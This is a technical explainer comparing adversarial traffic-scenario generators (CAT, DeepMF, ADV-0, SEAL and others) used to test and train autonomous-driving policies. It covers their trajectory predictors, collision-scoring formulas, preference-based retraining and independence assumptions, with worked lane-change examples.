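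The spacing between goals may also cause the search to miss a cut-in that would work only at a particular distance. Zhang and colleagues set the suppression distance to 7.2 meters, about twice the width of an American traffic lane. If one candidate for the left-hand car stays in its lane, another that moves into the ego vehicle's lane has to end about six meters farther ahead or behind.

The completion network also predicts only one path for each goal. It learns to minimize the average distance between its predictions and recorded paths, so it tends to predict a typical way of reaching the goal. A driver could reach the same point by braking hard and then speeding up, and the ego vehicle might not be prepared for the sudden braking. The goals at three and five seconds capture some of this variation, but not a sharp maneuver that lasts half a second.

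DenseTNT also does not guarantee that a vehicle could follow its paths, because it outputs positions without simulating a car. In KG-ASG's tests, 58.8% of attacks exceeded acceleration limits before Wang and colleagues imposed rules and physical constraints.

The search can pick a rare trajectory over a common one, but only from the candidates that DenseTNT generates. Suppose the 32 candidates for the left-hand car include several cut-ins, but none in which the car cuts in and immediately brakes. An ego policy that has learned to handle all 32 will look safe in that scene, even if cutting in and braking would cause a crash.

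This problem worsens as training continues. At first, the policy crashes in response to ordinary maneuvers, which DenseTNT readily generates. Once the policy improves, it fails only in response to unusual maneuvers. A model of normal traffic assigns these almost no probability, so DenseTNT generates fewer useful attacks.

### Retraining the generator

ADV-0 keeps DenseTNT but continues to train it while the ego policy learns. The target is a distribution that reweights normal traffic by how badly the policy does:

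P*(Y | X) ∝ P_prior(Y | X) · exp(−J(Y) / τ)

Y is the adversary's trajectory, and J(Y) is the ego vehicle's expected total reward when the adversary follows it. A trajectory is more probable if it was already plausible or if it lowers the reward. The temperature τ controls how strongly the reward affects this probability.

The ego vehicle's reward is one point for each meter of progress and ten for reaching its destination, minus ten for a crash or for leaving the road. An adversary that forces the ego vehicle to stop at a junction for the rest of the scene therefore counts as a successful attack, whereas CAT would not count it.

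The system can't sample from this distribution directly because nobody knows its normalizing constant. It instead learns from pairs of candidates, with the same technique that AI developers use to tune language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator produces 32 candidates for each scene in a batch.
2. ADV-0 estimates the ego vehicle's reward under each candidate.
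3. It forms pairs of candidates and marks the one with the lower reward as preferred. The rewards must differ by more than 5 points and the trajectories by more than 2 meters, so that small errors in the estimate don't decide the ranking.
4. It adjusts the generator to make the preferred candidates more probable relative to the rejected ones.

For a preferred candidate Y_w and a rejected one Y_l, the loss is:

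L = −log σ( τ · [ log( G(Y_w) / G_ref(Y_w) ) − log( G(Y_l) / G_ref(Y_l) ) ] )

G is the generator's current probability for a trajectory, G_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original DenseTNT, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as Y_w becomes more probable relative to G_ref and Y_l becomes less probable. Doubling the probability of a rare cut-in from 1% to 2% affects the loss as much as doubling that of a common one from 10% to 20%. The comparison with the frozen copy also discourages the generator from drifting far from human driving.

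This changes which trajectories are among the 32, so a maneuver that was too improbable to survive the selection of goals can enter the list over several rounds. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that the resulting attacks have lower and more widely spread likelihoods than CAT's but score similarly for realism. Using the retrained generator to attack policies trained without it lowered the ego vehicle's reward by a further 5%, a modest gain in attack strength.

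The generator has to be retrained for as long as the ego policy changes. In one comparison, a generator trained on pairs ranked against the initial policy and then kept fixed produced an ego policy that crashed in 37.8% of tests. The crash rate was lower with the original DenseTNT and ADV-0's selection rule (31.4%), and even with training on unaltered recordings (34.4%). Continual retraining lowered the rate to 25.5%. A generator tuned to an early policy's weaknesses probably keeps producing attacks that the improved policy has already learned to avoid.

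ADV-0 only partly overcomes the limits of a fixed predictor. Its generator learns only from its own candidates, so a maneuver that never appears among them can't become a preferred example, though it may become more likely if similar maneuvers are preferred. The goals still lie on the same one-meter grid, with a single path to each.

Other recent methods do not choose from a list of candidates. CCFM uses flow matching, which turns random noise in small steps into a sequence of accelerations and turning rates. After each step, it shifts the sequence to the nearest one that would produce the chosen type of collision, with the right point of contact, relative heading and severity. It then blends the result with the starting noise so that the early steps stay close to what the model learned from real traffic. CCFM can therefore produce trajectories that no fixed list would contain. But it assumes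 a collision from the start, whereas DenseTNT gives each candidate a probability, so a search can weigh how dangerous a trajectory is against how plausible it is.

*Seeking to Collide* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose the most dangerous intention for a vehicle, such as a sudden cut-in. Other language models then write a program that calculates an end point and draws a smooth path to it. If the path causes no danger in simulation, a language model revises the program and the system tests it again. The system saves successful programs for reuse in similar scenes. Its attacks are limited to maneuvers that the language models can generate and express in code, but these may include some that DenseTNT would not propose because it assigns them too low a probability.

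### DeepMF: a second network for the response

DeepMF then uses a second DenseTNT to predict how the ego vehicle would respond to each of the adversary's candidate trajectories. Li and colleagues feed each candidate to this conditional model much as M2I does, as extra line segments and extra image channels, and the model returns a set of ego trajectories with scores.

The network runs separately for each candidate adversary trajectory, so the ego vehicle's predicted response can change with the trajectory. If the network predicts that the ego vehicle will brake for a hard cut-in, the search could favor a later cut-in that leaves no time to brake.

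But the network predicts how a human-like driver would respond, because it learned from recorded traffic and has no input that describes the system under test. Its forecast for a given scene is the same whether the ego vehicle is following the replay planner, the IDM planner or a neural network in its first hour of training. Any evasive maneuver it predicts for the replay planner is therefore wrong.

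DeepMF partly corrects for this by replanning. Its most frequently updated version recomputes the attack every second from the latest state of the traffic. If the tested system brakes earlier than a human would, the next forecast starts from a slower ego vehicle and the adversary adjusts. However, the network still predicts the remaining seconds as if a human were driving.

Like M2I's conditional predictor, the network may also be unreliable for the most dangerous candidates, which have few counterparts in the recordings.

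### CAT: the policy's own drives

Zhang and colleagues considered a conditional predictor but rejected it because it would introduce bias. A policy early in its training may weave, stop for no reason or drive off the road, and a predictor trained on human driving gives such behavior almost no probability. An attack planned with that predictor can therefore miss the vehicle the policy controls.

CAT therefore uses no predictor for the ego vehicle. It stores the policy's most recent drives in each scene, up to five during training, and treats them as samples of what the policy might do next time.

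Each stored drive has a weight, which CAT builds up step by step. It starts at 1 and multiplies the weight at each moment by the probability that the policy gave to the action it took:

P_{k+1} = P_k · π(a_k | s_k)

Here s_k is what the policy observed at step k, and a_k is the steering, throttle and braking it chose. A drive made up of typical actions therefore gets more weight than one that includes an unlikely action.

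Small differences in the action probabilities compound over the 80 steps of an eight-second drive. If the policy gave each action a probability of 0.95 in one drive and 0.90 in another, the first drive would weigh about 75 times as much. One of the five stored drives may therefore receive almost all the weight. The weights are also hard to interpret in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their learning algorithm, TD3, trains a policy that outputs a single action in each situation, so the probabilities presumably reflect the random noise added to encourage exploration. ADV-0 also stores the last five drives in each scene but weights them equally.

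A new scene has no stored drives, so ADV-0 first lets the policy drive through it once against the unaltered recorded traffic. When CAT tests a finished system, it needs only one recorded drive, and the weight has no effect because there are no other drives to compare. Testers can use this single-drive version on any driving system they can run in the simulator, even if they can't see how it works inside.

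The stored drives show how the tested system behaves, including mistakes that no human driver would make. If the policy always drifts towards the lane marking in a certain bend, the stored drives contain that drift, and CAT can choose a trajectory that exploits it. DeepMF's network lacks this information.

The stored drives don't show how the policy would respond to the candidate being scored. CAT compares all 32 candidates with the same five drives, each of which was a reaction to an earlier attack. Suppose the left-hand car went straight in all five, so the ego vehicle kept its speed. CAT will then score a hard cut-in as though the ego vehicle would keep its speed again, and will probably overestimate the danger. The opposite error is also possible. If the policy braked to avoid the last attack, CAT will favor a trajectory that hits a braking car, although the policy may have no reason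 to brake next time.

The stored drives can also be out of date. Zhang and colleagues train on 400 scenes in random order, so the policy returns to a given scene about once every 400 drives on average. The oldest of a scene's five stored drives is therefore about 2,000 drives old, and the policy may have changed considerably since then.

### How much the missing information matters

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with a version of M2I that they had adapted for attacks. The M2I version estimates the ego vehicle's response from human driving. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it caused collisions in 19% of scenes, while CAT, using a single recorded drive, caused them in 62%. In one intersection example, M2I mispredicted the ego vehicle's reaction, and the expected crash didn't happen.

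This result isn't clear evidence against conditional prediction. DeepMF also predicts a human-like response, and its version without replanning hit the IDM planner in 84% of scenes, compared with 41% for the adapted M2I. The two experiments used different scenes and chose the adversary differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that M2I's poor result came partly from its implementation. However, DeepMF's published tests cover only the replay and IDM planners, so they don't address Zhang and colleagues' main concern, a learned policy that drives unlike a person.

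*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests the stored drives more directly. At four points in training, the researchers took 20 new scenes with 32 candidates each and ran the current policy against every candidate. They repeated this with five random seeds, for a total of 12,800 simulated drives, and compared the policy's actual rewards with the estimates from the stored drives.

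Ranking based on the stored drives put pairs of clearly different candidates in the correct order 80% of the time. The most harmful candidate ranked first in 61% of cases and in the top four in 84%. An estimate based only on replay identified it in just 35% of cases, which shows that information about the tested system helps.

Attacks chosen with the stored drives left the ego vehicle with an average reward of 29.9, compared with 43.2 for randomly chosen candidates and 27.6 for the best possible choice. The stored drives achieved about 85% of the possible reduction, even though they don't reflect how the policy would respond to the new trajectory. This may not hold for systems that react more strongly, since the most harmful candidate for a highly evasive driver may look harmless against its old drives.

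### Attempts to combine the two designs

An ideal forecast of the ego vehicle's response would depend on both the tested system and the adversary's new trajectory. One way to get the true response is to run the system against every candidate trajectory, as in the experiment with 12,800 drives, but this requires 32 simulated drives per scene.

KG-ASG tests the planner against one attack at a time. It chooses each attack using a reference path for the ego vehicle, which at first comes from the recording or a prediction, and then lets the planner drive through the scene. If the planner escapes, its actual drive becomes the reference for the next attack. KG-ASG also adapts that attack to the escape, exposing the danger later if the planner braked early, or blocking the side it steered toward if it steered away. This repeats for up to five rounds.

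Wang and colleagues found that these extra rounds raised the collision rate by 8 percentage points against the IDM planner and by 14 against a stronger controller called Expert. KG-ASG uses the tested planner's response to an attack very similar to the next one, which is closer to the ideal than CAT's older drives. Within each round, though, it still compares every candidate with the same reference path. The planner may respond differently to the new attack, and KG-ASG can detect this only by running the attack.

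CCFM uses the tested planner's intended trajectory directly and updates both vehicles' plans every half second. Each attack therefore targets the planner's current plan, and the planner's response appears in its next plan, half a second later. This works only if the planner produces an explicit trajectory. Many policies trained by reinforcement learning, including the one in CAT, output only steering, throttle and braking for the next moment, so CCFM would need another way to forecast their trajectories.

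None of these systems trains a conditional predictor on the tested system's own drives, which would be the most direct way to combine the two designs. This would be difficult for a policy still in training, because the predictor would need constant retraining and CAT stores at most 2,000 drives across its 400 scenes. A finished driving system doesn't change between tests, so its developers could record as many responses as they needed and train DeepMF's second network on those instead of on human driving.

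## Scoring every pair and choosing the adversary's trajectory

At this stage, a collision search has a list of candidate trajectories for the adversary and, for each one, a list of possible ego trajectories. All of them carry probabilities, which come from the predictors or stored drives described above. CAT and DeepMF combine these into one score for each candidate i:

S(i) = P(adversary i) · Σ_j P(ego j | i) · C(i, j)

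P(adversary i) is the probability that the adversary takes trajectory i, and P(ego j | i) is the probability that the ego vehicle responds with trajectory j. C(i, j) is the *collision likelihood*, which in the simplest version is 1 if the two trajectories collide and 0 if they don't. Summing P(ego j | i) × C(i, j) over j gives the predicted probability of a collision if the adversary takes trajectory i. Multiplying that sum by P(adversary i) gives the trajectory's score, which is the predicted probability that the adversary takes it and a collision follows. The adversary drives the candidate with the highest score.

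The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues ask which pair of trajectories is most probable in a scene that ends in a collision:

P(Y_ego, Y_adv | collision, X) ∝ P(Y_adv | X) · P(Y_ego | Y_adv, X) · P(collision | Y_ego, Y_adv)

The first two factors on the right are the marginal and conditional predictions from M2I's split. The ∝ sign omits the denominator, the overall probability of a collision in the scene, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect their ranking. Summing the right-hand side over the ego trajectories gives S(i). Li and colleagues reach the same expression by starting with the overall probability of a collision and looking for the adversary trajectory that contributes most to it.

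Both derivations lead to the most probable cause of a crash, which may not be the most dangerous trajectory. A rare move that always causes a crash can score lower than a common one that sometimes does.

### What counts as a collision

The collision check represents each vehicle as a rectangle with its real length and width, placed at the predicted position and turned to the predicted heading. Two trajectories collide if the rectangles overlap at the same time step. ADV-0 tests this with the *separating axis theorem*. The rectangles don't touch if the shadows they cast on some line parallel to a side of either rectangle don't overlap. There are at most four such directions to check, so the test is quick.

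In DeepMF's algorithm, C is 1 for an overlap and 0 otherwise. CAT instead uses

C(i, j) = α^k, with α = 0.99

where k is the first time step at which the rectangles overlap. At ten steps a second, a collision after one second counts 0.90, one after four seconds (step 40) counts about 0.67, and one at the end of the eight seconds counts 0.45. Zhang and colleagues introduce the discount because predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. They call it a heuristic, and add that a simulation or a trained classifier could supply the collision likelihood instead.

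The discount makes the earliest possible collision count only 2.2 times as much as the latest, whereas the probabilities of two candidates can easily differ tenfold. When CAT tests a finished system with a single recorded drive, using the score is therefore nearly the same as choosing the most probable candidate that collides with the recorded drive.

Neither version of C measures how severe the crash is or who caused it. A bumper touch at walking pace scores the same as a head-on collision at the same moment, and a near miss of two centimeters scores zero.

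### The lane change, scored

In the two-lane example, suppose the predictor now gives the left-hand car three candidate trajectories: going straight (probability 0.6), a gentle cut-in (0.3) and a hard cut-in (0.1). The table lists the ego vehicle's predicted responses to each, without CAT's discount.

| Adversary's trajectory | Ego vehicle's response | Collision? | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
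| Straight (0.6) | Any (1.0) | No | 0.60 |
| Gentle cut-in (0.3) | Brakes (0.8) | No | 0.24 |
| Gentle cut-in (0.3) | Continues (0.2) | Yes | 0.06 |
| Hard cut-in (0.1) | Brakes (0.5) | Yes | 0.05 |
| Hard cut-in (0.1) | Continues (0.4) | Yes | 0.04 |
| Hard cut-in (0.1) | Swerves (0.1) | No | 0.01 |

Each candidate's score is the sum of the probabilities in its colliding rows. Going straight scores 0, the gentle cut-in scores 0.06 and the hard cut-in scores 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, so the adversary cuts in hard. The three scores add up to 0.15, the predicted probability of a crash in this scene. If a crash happens, there is a 60% chance (0.09 / 0.15) that the hard cut-in caused it and a 40% chance that the gentle one did.

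CAT's discount would rarely change this choice, because the gentle cut-in would score higher only if its collision came at least 41 steps (4.1 seconds) before the hard cut-in's.

The result is more sensitive to the adversary's probabilities. If the gentle cut-in had a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would score 0.10 and be chosen, even though the ego vehicle would avoid a collision four times out of five. A tester who wanted more crashes could reduce the influence of the adversary's probability, for example by taking its square root. The hard cut-in would then have the highest score by a wide margin, but the driving would be less typical.

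### The sum and the best pair

DeepMF's pseudocode uses the sum, but the text of the paper describes multiplying the two probabilities in each pair and giving the adversary the trajectory from the most probable colliding pair. In the table, that pair is the gentle cut-in with the ego vehicle continuing, at 0.06. The most probable pair with a hard cut-in has a probability of 0.05, so this rule chooses the gentle cut-in. The paper doesn't specify which rule produced its published results.

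The sum is higher for a trajectory that leaves the ego vehicle few ways to avoid a crash, because every failed response adds to the score. The best-pair rule counts only one failed response for each trajectory, so it favors trajectories with one likely outcome that happens to be a crash. Here it chooses the gentle cut-in, which will cause a crash in 20% of runs if the forecasts in the table are right, compared with 90% for the hard cut-in.

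The best-pair rule also depends on how finely the predictor divides the ego vehicle's behavior. If it merged "brakes" and "continues" after a hard cut-in into a single response, "stays in the lane," with probability 0.9, the driving would be the same and the sum would still be 0.09. But the best pair for the hard cut-in would rise from 0.05 to 0.09, and the rule would switch to that trajectory. A predictor that returns dozens of separate trajectories constantly makes such divisions, which have little to do with danger.

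Still, the best pair gives the tester one complete forecast of a crash, which is easy to inspect and compare with what happens in the simulation. The sum can include many improbable responses, for which a predictor's estimates are usually least reliable.

Both rules can go wrong if the probabilities for different candidates aren't on the same scale. DenseTNT spreads its probability over thousands of possible end points but keeps only a limited number of them, so the probabilities of the remaining trajectories add up to less than 1. When the ego vehicle's response to a candidate is hard to predict, more of the probability falls on discarded end points, so that candidate scores lower than an equally dangerous one with a more predictable response. Rescaling the probabilities of each candidate's responses to add up to 1 would fix this, but Li and colleagues don't describe such a step.

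CAT avoids the problem because it compares every candidate with the same stored drives. Each drive has the same weight for all 32 candidates, so multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When no pair collides

When none of the adversary's candidate trajectories reaches the ego vehicle, the sum rule gives them all a score of zero and so cannot rank them.

When no pair collides, DeepMF, as described in its paper, drops the collision requirement and picks the most probable pair, so in practice the adversary drives normally. If DeepMF plans the full eight seconds at once, the attack fails from the start. The version that replans every second can search again a second later, when the vehicles may have moved into positions that make a collision possible.

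Zhang and colleagues specify no such fallback for CAT. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2025), whose later system *SEAL* builds on CAT's approach, describe CAT as choosing the candidate that comes closest to a collision. That fallback is more aggressive than DeepMF's and may still cause a crash if the ego vehicle drives differently from its stored drives.

Scenes with no colliding candidate seem to be fairly rare in the data that CAT uses. An attack whose planned trajectory hits the replay planner's path should also hit it in simulation. CAT caused a collision with the replay planner in 91% of scenes, which suggests that no more than about a tenth of them lacked a colliding candidate. However, Waymo chose these scenes for their close interactions, so a search on ordinary traffic would probably find no colliding candidate more often.

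### Adding a penalty for jerky motion

The candidate's probability is meant to keep the attack realistic, but DenseTNT assigns it to the end point, so a smooth path and a violent one to the same place would get the same probability. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third factor to the score, based on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

They built their platform to test end-to-end models such as UniAD and VAD, neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Each scene runs twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded paths while the model drives the ego vehicle, and the platform stores the ego vehicle's trajectory. It then scores 32 DenseTNT candidates for the adversary against that one trajectory:

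Score(i) = p_i · (c_i)^w_c · exp(−w_j · J_i), with c_i = γ^(t_i − 1)

Here p_i is the candidate's probability, t_i is the time step of the first collision, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and J_i is the candidate's normalized jerk. The weights w_c and w_j scale the collision and smoothness terms. The adversary drives the highest-scoring candidate in the second run.

The score does not sum over ego responses because the platform has only one ego trajectory. Its first two factors work much like CAT's score for a single drive. Raising γ^(t − 1) to the power w_c is the same as choosing a different γ, so the weight w_c only changes how much higher early collisions score than late ones. It can't make collisions in general matter more, because a candidate that never collides scores zero regardless of w_c.

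The smoothness factor adds something new by penalizing jerk. If w_j is 1, a candidate with a normalized jerk of 0.2 keeps 82% of its score, and one with a jerk of 0.8 keeps 45%. Between two equally probable trajectories that collide at the same moment, the adversary takes the smoother one. A trajectory with high jerk is still chosen if it is probable enough and the alternatives are poor.

The smoothness penalty also pushes the search away from trajectories in which the adversary brakes violently. Real drivers brake this way when something runs into the road, and an autonomous vehicle needs to cope when the car in front does so.

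### Scoring the ego vehicle's whole drive

The scores so far measure only collisions, but a driving policy learns from a reward that also includes progress. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving progress out by proving that the adversary that minimizes the ego vehicle's reward is the one most likely to collide with it. The proof assumes that the policy always heads for its destination and that any collision ends the scene.

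These assumptions leave gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ego vehicle that crashes loses one point, the same as it earns for a meter of progress, plus the points it would have earned over the remaining distance. It therefore loses very little by crashing just before its destination. A policy that stops behind a blocked lane can lose far more without a collision, but such a policy breaks the first assumption.

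ADV-0 replaces the collision term with an estimate of the ego vehicle's total reward, or *return*. For each candidate, it scores each of the ego vehicle's stored drives one time step at a time, stopping at the first success or failure. Progress, success and failure earn the same points as in the reward described earlier. Success means covering 95% of the route, and failure means overlapping the adversary's box or straying more than ten meters sideways from the route. The estimated return J(i) is the average score over the stored drives, and the candidate with the lowest J(i) is the most harmful.

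Suppose the autonomous vehicle covers 80 meters at a steady 10 meters a second in a stored drive and reaches its destination, for a return of 90. A candidate trajectory that hits the vehicle after 30 meters cuts the return to 20, and one that hits it after 60 meters cuts the return to 50. CAT's discount would give the earlier collision only 1.35 times the weight of the later one.

A stored drive doesn't change when the adversary's trajectory does, so a candidate trajectory can lower the drive's estimated total reward only by colliding with the ego vehicle. If a candidate would make the ego vehicle stop and wait, the estimate doesn't include the lost progress. Unlike a plain collision check, though, it measures how much reward each collision would remove, taking into account whether the drive would otherwise have succeeded.

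In the simulated comparison with a reacting policy, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tested a version that scored candidates only by collisions. This version caused more crashes than the return estimate did, 57% against 51%. But the return estimate caused other failures in more scenes, 21% against 8%, and left the ego vehicle with a lower average return, 29.9 against 34.6. The other failures probably occur when the policy reacts to the attack and avoids the crash by leaving the road or giving up progress.

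### Choosing at random

CAT always takes the highest-scoring candidate. The same scene with the same stored drives therefore produces the same attack every time. ADV-0 draws a candidate at random during training, with probabilities that favor low returns:

P(choose i) = exp(−J(i) / τ) / Σ_n exp(−J(n) / τ)

At a very high temperature τ, all candidates become equally likely to be chosen, and as τ approaches zero, the most harmful candidate is always chosen. ADV-0 uses τ = 0.1 for training and a value near zero for testing, where the aim is to find the worst case.

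At a temperature of 0.1, a candidate whose estimated return is one point lower than another's is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. Returns are measured in meters of progress, so the choice is meaningfully random only among candidates that are almost equally harmful. Even so, the researchers found that training at 0.1 gave better policies than training near zero. They think that near zero, an overly aggressive adversary overwhelms the policy early in training. At a temperature of 5, the attacks were too weak to expose the policy's weaknesses consistently.

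The formula for the draw also omits P(adversary i), although ADV-0's target distribution includes it. The reasoning is that the generator already accounted for plausibility when it proposed the 32 candidates. That would be true if it drew them at random in proportion to their probability, but DenseTNT picks the most probable end points that are far enough apart. An unlikely trajectory and a very likely one can therefore each be on the list once, and the draw treats them as equally plausible. In the lane-change example, it would treat the hard cut-in as being as plausible as going straight, even though the cut-in is six times less probable. This may partly explain why ADV-0's attacks have lower likelihoods than CAT's.

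Choosing candidates by plausibility alone, using the generator's own scores, caused no more crashes than the unaltered recordings did. The IDM planner crashed in 19% of scenes in both cases, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 12%, compared with 17% on the recordings. Choosing by estimated return raised the crash rates to 40% for the IDM planner and 36% for the learned policy, with the same pretrained generator and before any retraining against a driving policy.

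### Scoring near misses and reactions

In the lane-change example, the ego vehicle brakes in 80% of gentle cut-ins, and neither CAT nor DeepMF gives the adversary any credit for that. Stoler and colleagues object that a maneuver that forces a hard stop or a swerve is useful for training even if nobody is hit. SEAL uses the same 32 DenseTNT candidates as CAT but scores them with two measures, each between 0 and 1:

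closeness = exp(−d / 8)

change = 1 − exp(−D / 8)

Here d is the smallest distance in meters between the two vehicles at any time step. D is the sum over all time steps of the distance between the ego vehicle's positions in two consecutive drives through the same scene. A large D means the adversary's new behavior made the ego vehicle drive differently.

Both values are known only after the simulation has run, so Stoler and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. They first simulated many scenes with an IDM driver in the ego vehicle and recorded both values. The network takes one stored drive of the ego vehicle and one candidate adversary trajectory, and predicts the two values for the drive that would follow. SEAL adds the two predictions, averages the sum over the last five stored drives, and picks the candidate with the highest average.

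The network partly accounts for the policy's reaction to the new trajectory, which CAT's stored drives lack. It starts from the tested policy's own driving and estimates how that driving would change. But it learned those changes from the IDM driver, which mainly reacts to the car ahead, so it may misjudge a policy that swerves.

Closeness depends on the distance between the vehicles' centers, not on their shapes. Two cars scraping side by side have centers about two meters apart and score 0.78, while two cars in a rear-end crash have centers nearly five meters apart and score about 0.55. A near miss in the next lane, with a one-meter gap between the cars, scores 0.69, which is higher than the rear-end crash.

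The change measure saturates quickly. If the ego vehicle's position differs by an average of half a meter over 80 time steps, D is 40 and the measure is 0.99. The measure can therefore show whether the ego vehicle reacted, but it hardly separates a slight adjustment from an emergency stop.

SEAL's score also omits the candidate's probability. Stoler and colleagues rely on a later step for realism. The adversary follows the chosen trajectory until shortly before the predicted moment of greatest risk. A separate policy then takes over, steering towards points along that trajectory while reacting to the ego vehicle. It draws on short maneuvers taken from simulated driving, such as braking hard or cutting off another car. The score therefore determines how the attack begins and where it is heading, but the adversary may depart from the chosen trajectory in the final seconds.

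To test the learned score separately, Stoler and colleagues replaced it with CAT's box-overlap check and kept the reactive adversary. Driving policies trained with the learned score did better in all five test settings, including unaltered recordings and attacks generated by other systems.

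## What the calculation treats as independent

Splitting a joint probability into a marginal and a conditional factor assumes nothing about how two drivers affect each other. In the lane-change example, the probability that the left-hand car cuts in gently and the ego vehicle continues is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The calculation can also start with the ego vehicle. If it always continues when the left-hand car goes straight, its total probability of continuing is 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.70. The left-hand car cuts in gently in 0.06 / 0.70, or about 8.6%, of those cases, and multiplying 0.70 by 8.6% gives 0.06 again.

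Neither order implies that one driver acted and the other reacted, because the arithmetic would be the same if both slowed for a red light without noticing each other. The arithmetic is valid only if both factors describe the same drivers in the same situations, and collision searches break this condition in several ways.

### CAT's two propositions

Zhang and colleagues base CAT on two propositions. The first equates lowering the policy's reward as far as possible with finding the most probable collision. The policy may drive the same scene in several ways, so the proof ends with a sum over its possible trajectories:

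max over Y_adv of Σ P(Y_ego, Y_adv | collision, X), for Y_ego drawn from 𝒴(π)

𝒴(π) stands for the trajectories that the policy π produces. The notation leaves out the adversary, although a policy that reacts would produce different trajectories for each Y_adv. This shorthand is harmless in the proposition, but CAT's algorithm actually treats the trajectories as independent of Y_adv.

The second proposition splits the probability inside the sum into the three factors of the score. Its premise is that the ego vehicle's trajectory depends "unidirectionally" on the adversary's, meaning that the adversary influences the ego vehicle but not the reverse. The proof applies Bayes' rule and drops X from the collision factor, because the two trajectories determine whether the vehicles collide. It then uses the premise to write the joint probability as P(Y_adv | X) · P(Y_ego | Y_adv, X), times a constant.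 But that step is the chain rule, which holds without the premise. Li and colleagues derive the same product for DeepMF without assuming anything about the direction of influence.

The premise lets people interpret the conditional factor as the ego vehicle's response and predict the adversary's trajectory as if the adversary did not react to the ego vehicle.

Suppose that in recorded traffic the driver in the right lane eases off half the time, for unrelated reasons. The driver in the left lane cuts in 40% of the time when this opens a gap and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Cut-ins then occur in 25% of the recordings, and the right-lane driver had already eased off in 80% of those. A conditional predictor would correctly learn this 80% probability. If it were treated as the probability of a response to the cut-in, it would suggest that cutting in makes most drivers yield, but nobody in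 the example yielded to a cut-in. An adversary that cut in regardless would find the gap closed half the time, instead of the 20% that the predictor implies. The marginal factor would also be misleading, because it would give the cut-in a probability of 25% even when the gap is closed, when people cut in only 10% of the time.

The premise that the adversary moves independently of the ego vehicle holds in the simulator, at least when the adversary follows a fixed path, because only the ego vehicle can react. But the predictors learned from traffic in which vehicles reacted to each other, so a search that relies on them may underestimate how dangerous a move is and overestimate how often a person would try it.

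### Stored drives leave out the reply

Because CAT compares every candidate with the same stored drives, its score is

S(i) = P(adversary i) · Σ_j P(ego j) · C(i, j)

where P(ego j) doesn't depend on i. CAT has in effect replaced P(Y_ego | Y_adv, X) with P(Y_ego | X), which treats the two trajectories as independent. This is the multiplication of marginal forecasts that M2I was designed to avoid. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-attacker*, a later system in the same family, write P(Y_ego | X) directly into their formula.

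Suppose the left-hand car went straight in most of the stored drives, so the ego vehicle continues with weight 0.9 and brakes with weight 0.1. The table compares the resulting scores with the earlier ones, which used a separate response to each move.

| Adversary's trajectory | Responses that end in a collision | Score with a separate response | Score with stored drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (0.6) | None | 0 | 0 |
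| Gentle cut-in (0.3) | Continues | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Hard cut-in (0.1) | Continues or brakes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |

The choice changes from the hard cut-in to the gentle one. CAT would estimate a 90% chance that the gentle cut-in causes a crash, but the ego vehicle would brake and escape in four runs out of five. The hard cut-in's score hardly changes, because the ego vehicle has almost no way to escape it. The error is therefore largest for attacks that the ego vehicle can avoid by ordinary braking, and it overstates their chance of causing a crash.

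The gentle cut-in would still rank first, with 0.21 against 0.099, if the calculation used the ego vehicle's exact overall probabilities in this example (0.70 for continuing, 0.29 for braking and 0.01 for swerving). The result therefore doesn't depend on an unusual set of stored drives.

The store corrects itself during training, but slowly. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes how ADV-0's stored drives shift from normal driving to defensive responses as attacks accumulate. Suppose a store holds five equally weighted drives, and the ego vehicle continues in all of them. CAT's rule picks the gentle cut-in, the ego vehicle brakes, and that drive replaces the oldest one. After four such rounds, the ego vehicle continues in only one of the five drives, the gentle cut-in's score has fallen to 0.06, and the rule picks the hard cut-in instead.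 With 400 training scenes in random order, four visits to one scene take about 1,600 drives.

### What the missing reply costs

The replay planner never reacts, so the independence assumption is exactly true for it, and it serves as a control. In the tests of CAT reported with ADV-0, each ego driver first drives through the unaltered scene. CAT plans an attack against that drive, and the scene runs again with the attack. The replay planner crashed in 90% of scenes, the IDM planner in 43%, and a learned policy in 37%. CAT had each driver's own trajectory from the first run, so most of the difference probably comes from reactions to the attack.

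Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop in their own tests, from 91% for the replay planner to 71% for the IDM planner and 62% for a learned policy. Using five drives instead of one, CAT recovered much of the loss against the IDM planner, reaching 86%, and reached 69% against the learned policy. The replay planner's rate stayed at 91%, because more drives help only if the driver's behavior varies between them.

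Leaving out the autonomous vehicle's reaction to the attack seems to matter much less in training. ADV-0 ranks candidate attacks by the returns it estimates from stored drives, and retrains its generator on those rankings. When the researchers replaced these estimates with true returns from simulating each attack, the resulting policies crashed in 23.7% of tests, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary version. Adding 10% noise to the estimates raised the rate only to 24.3%. Retraining depends on which of two candidates is worse, so it can tolerate considerable error in the returns, more than a tester can when looking for the worst attack on a finished system.

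In ADV-0's test against simulated drives, a neural network that predicted the returns ranked the most harmful candidate first in 51% of cases, compared with 61% for the stored drives. The network could in principle have learned how the policy reacts, but only from the policy's past experience.

Li and colleagues criticize CAT for ignoring how the ego vehicle interacts with the adversary, but they don't test DeepMF without its conditional predictor. DeepMF also differs from CAT in how it chooses the adversary and in its replanning, so its results can't show how much the predictor contributes.

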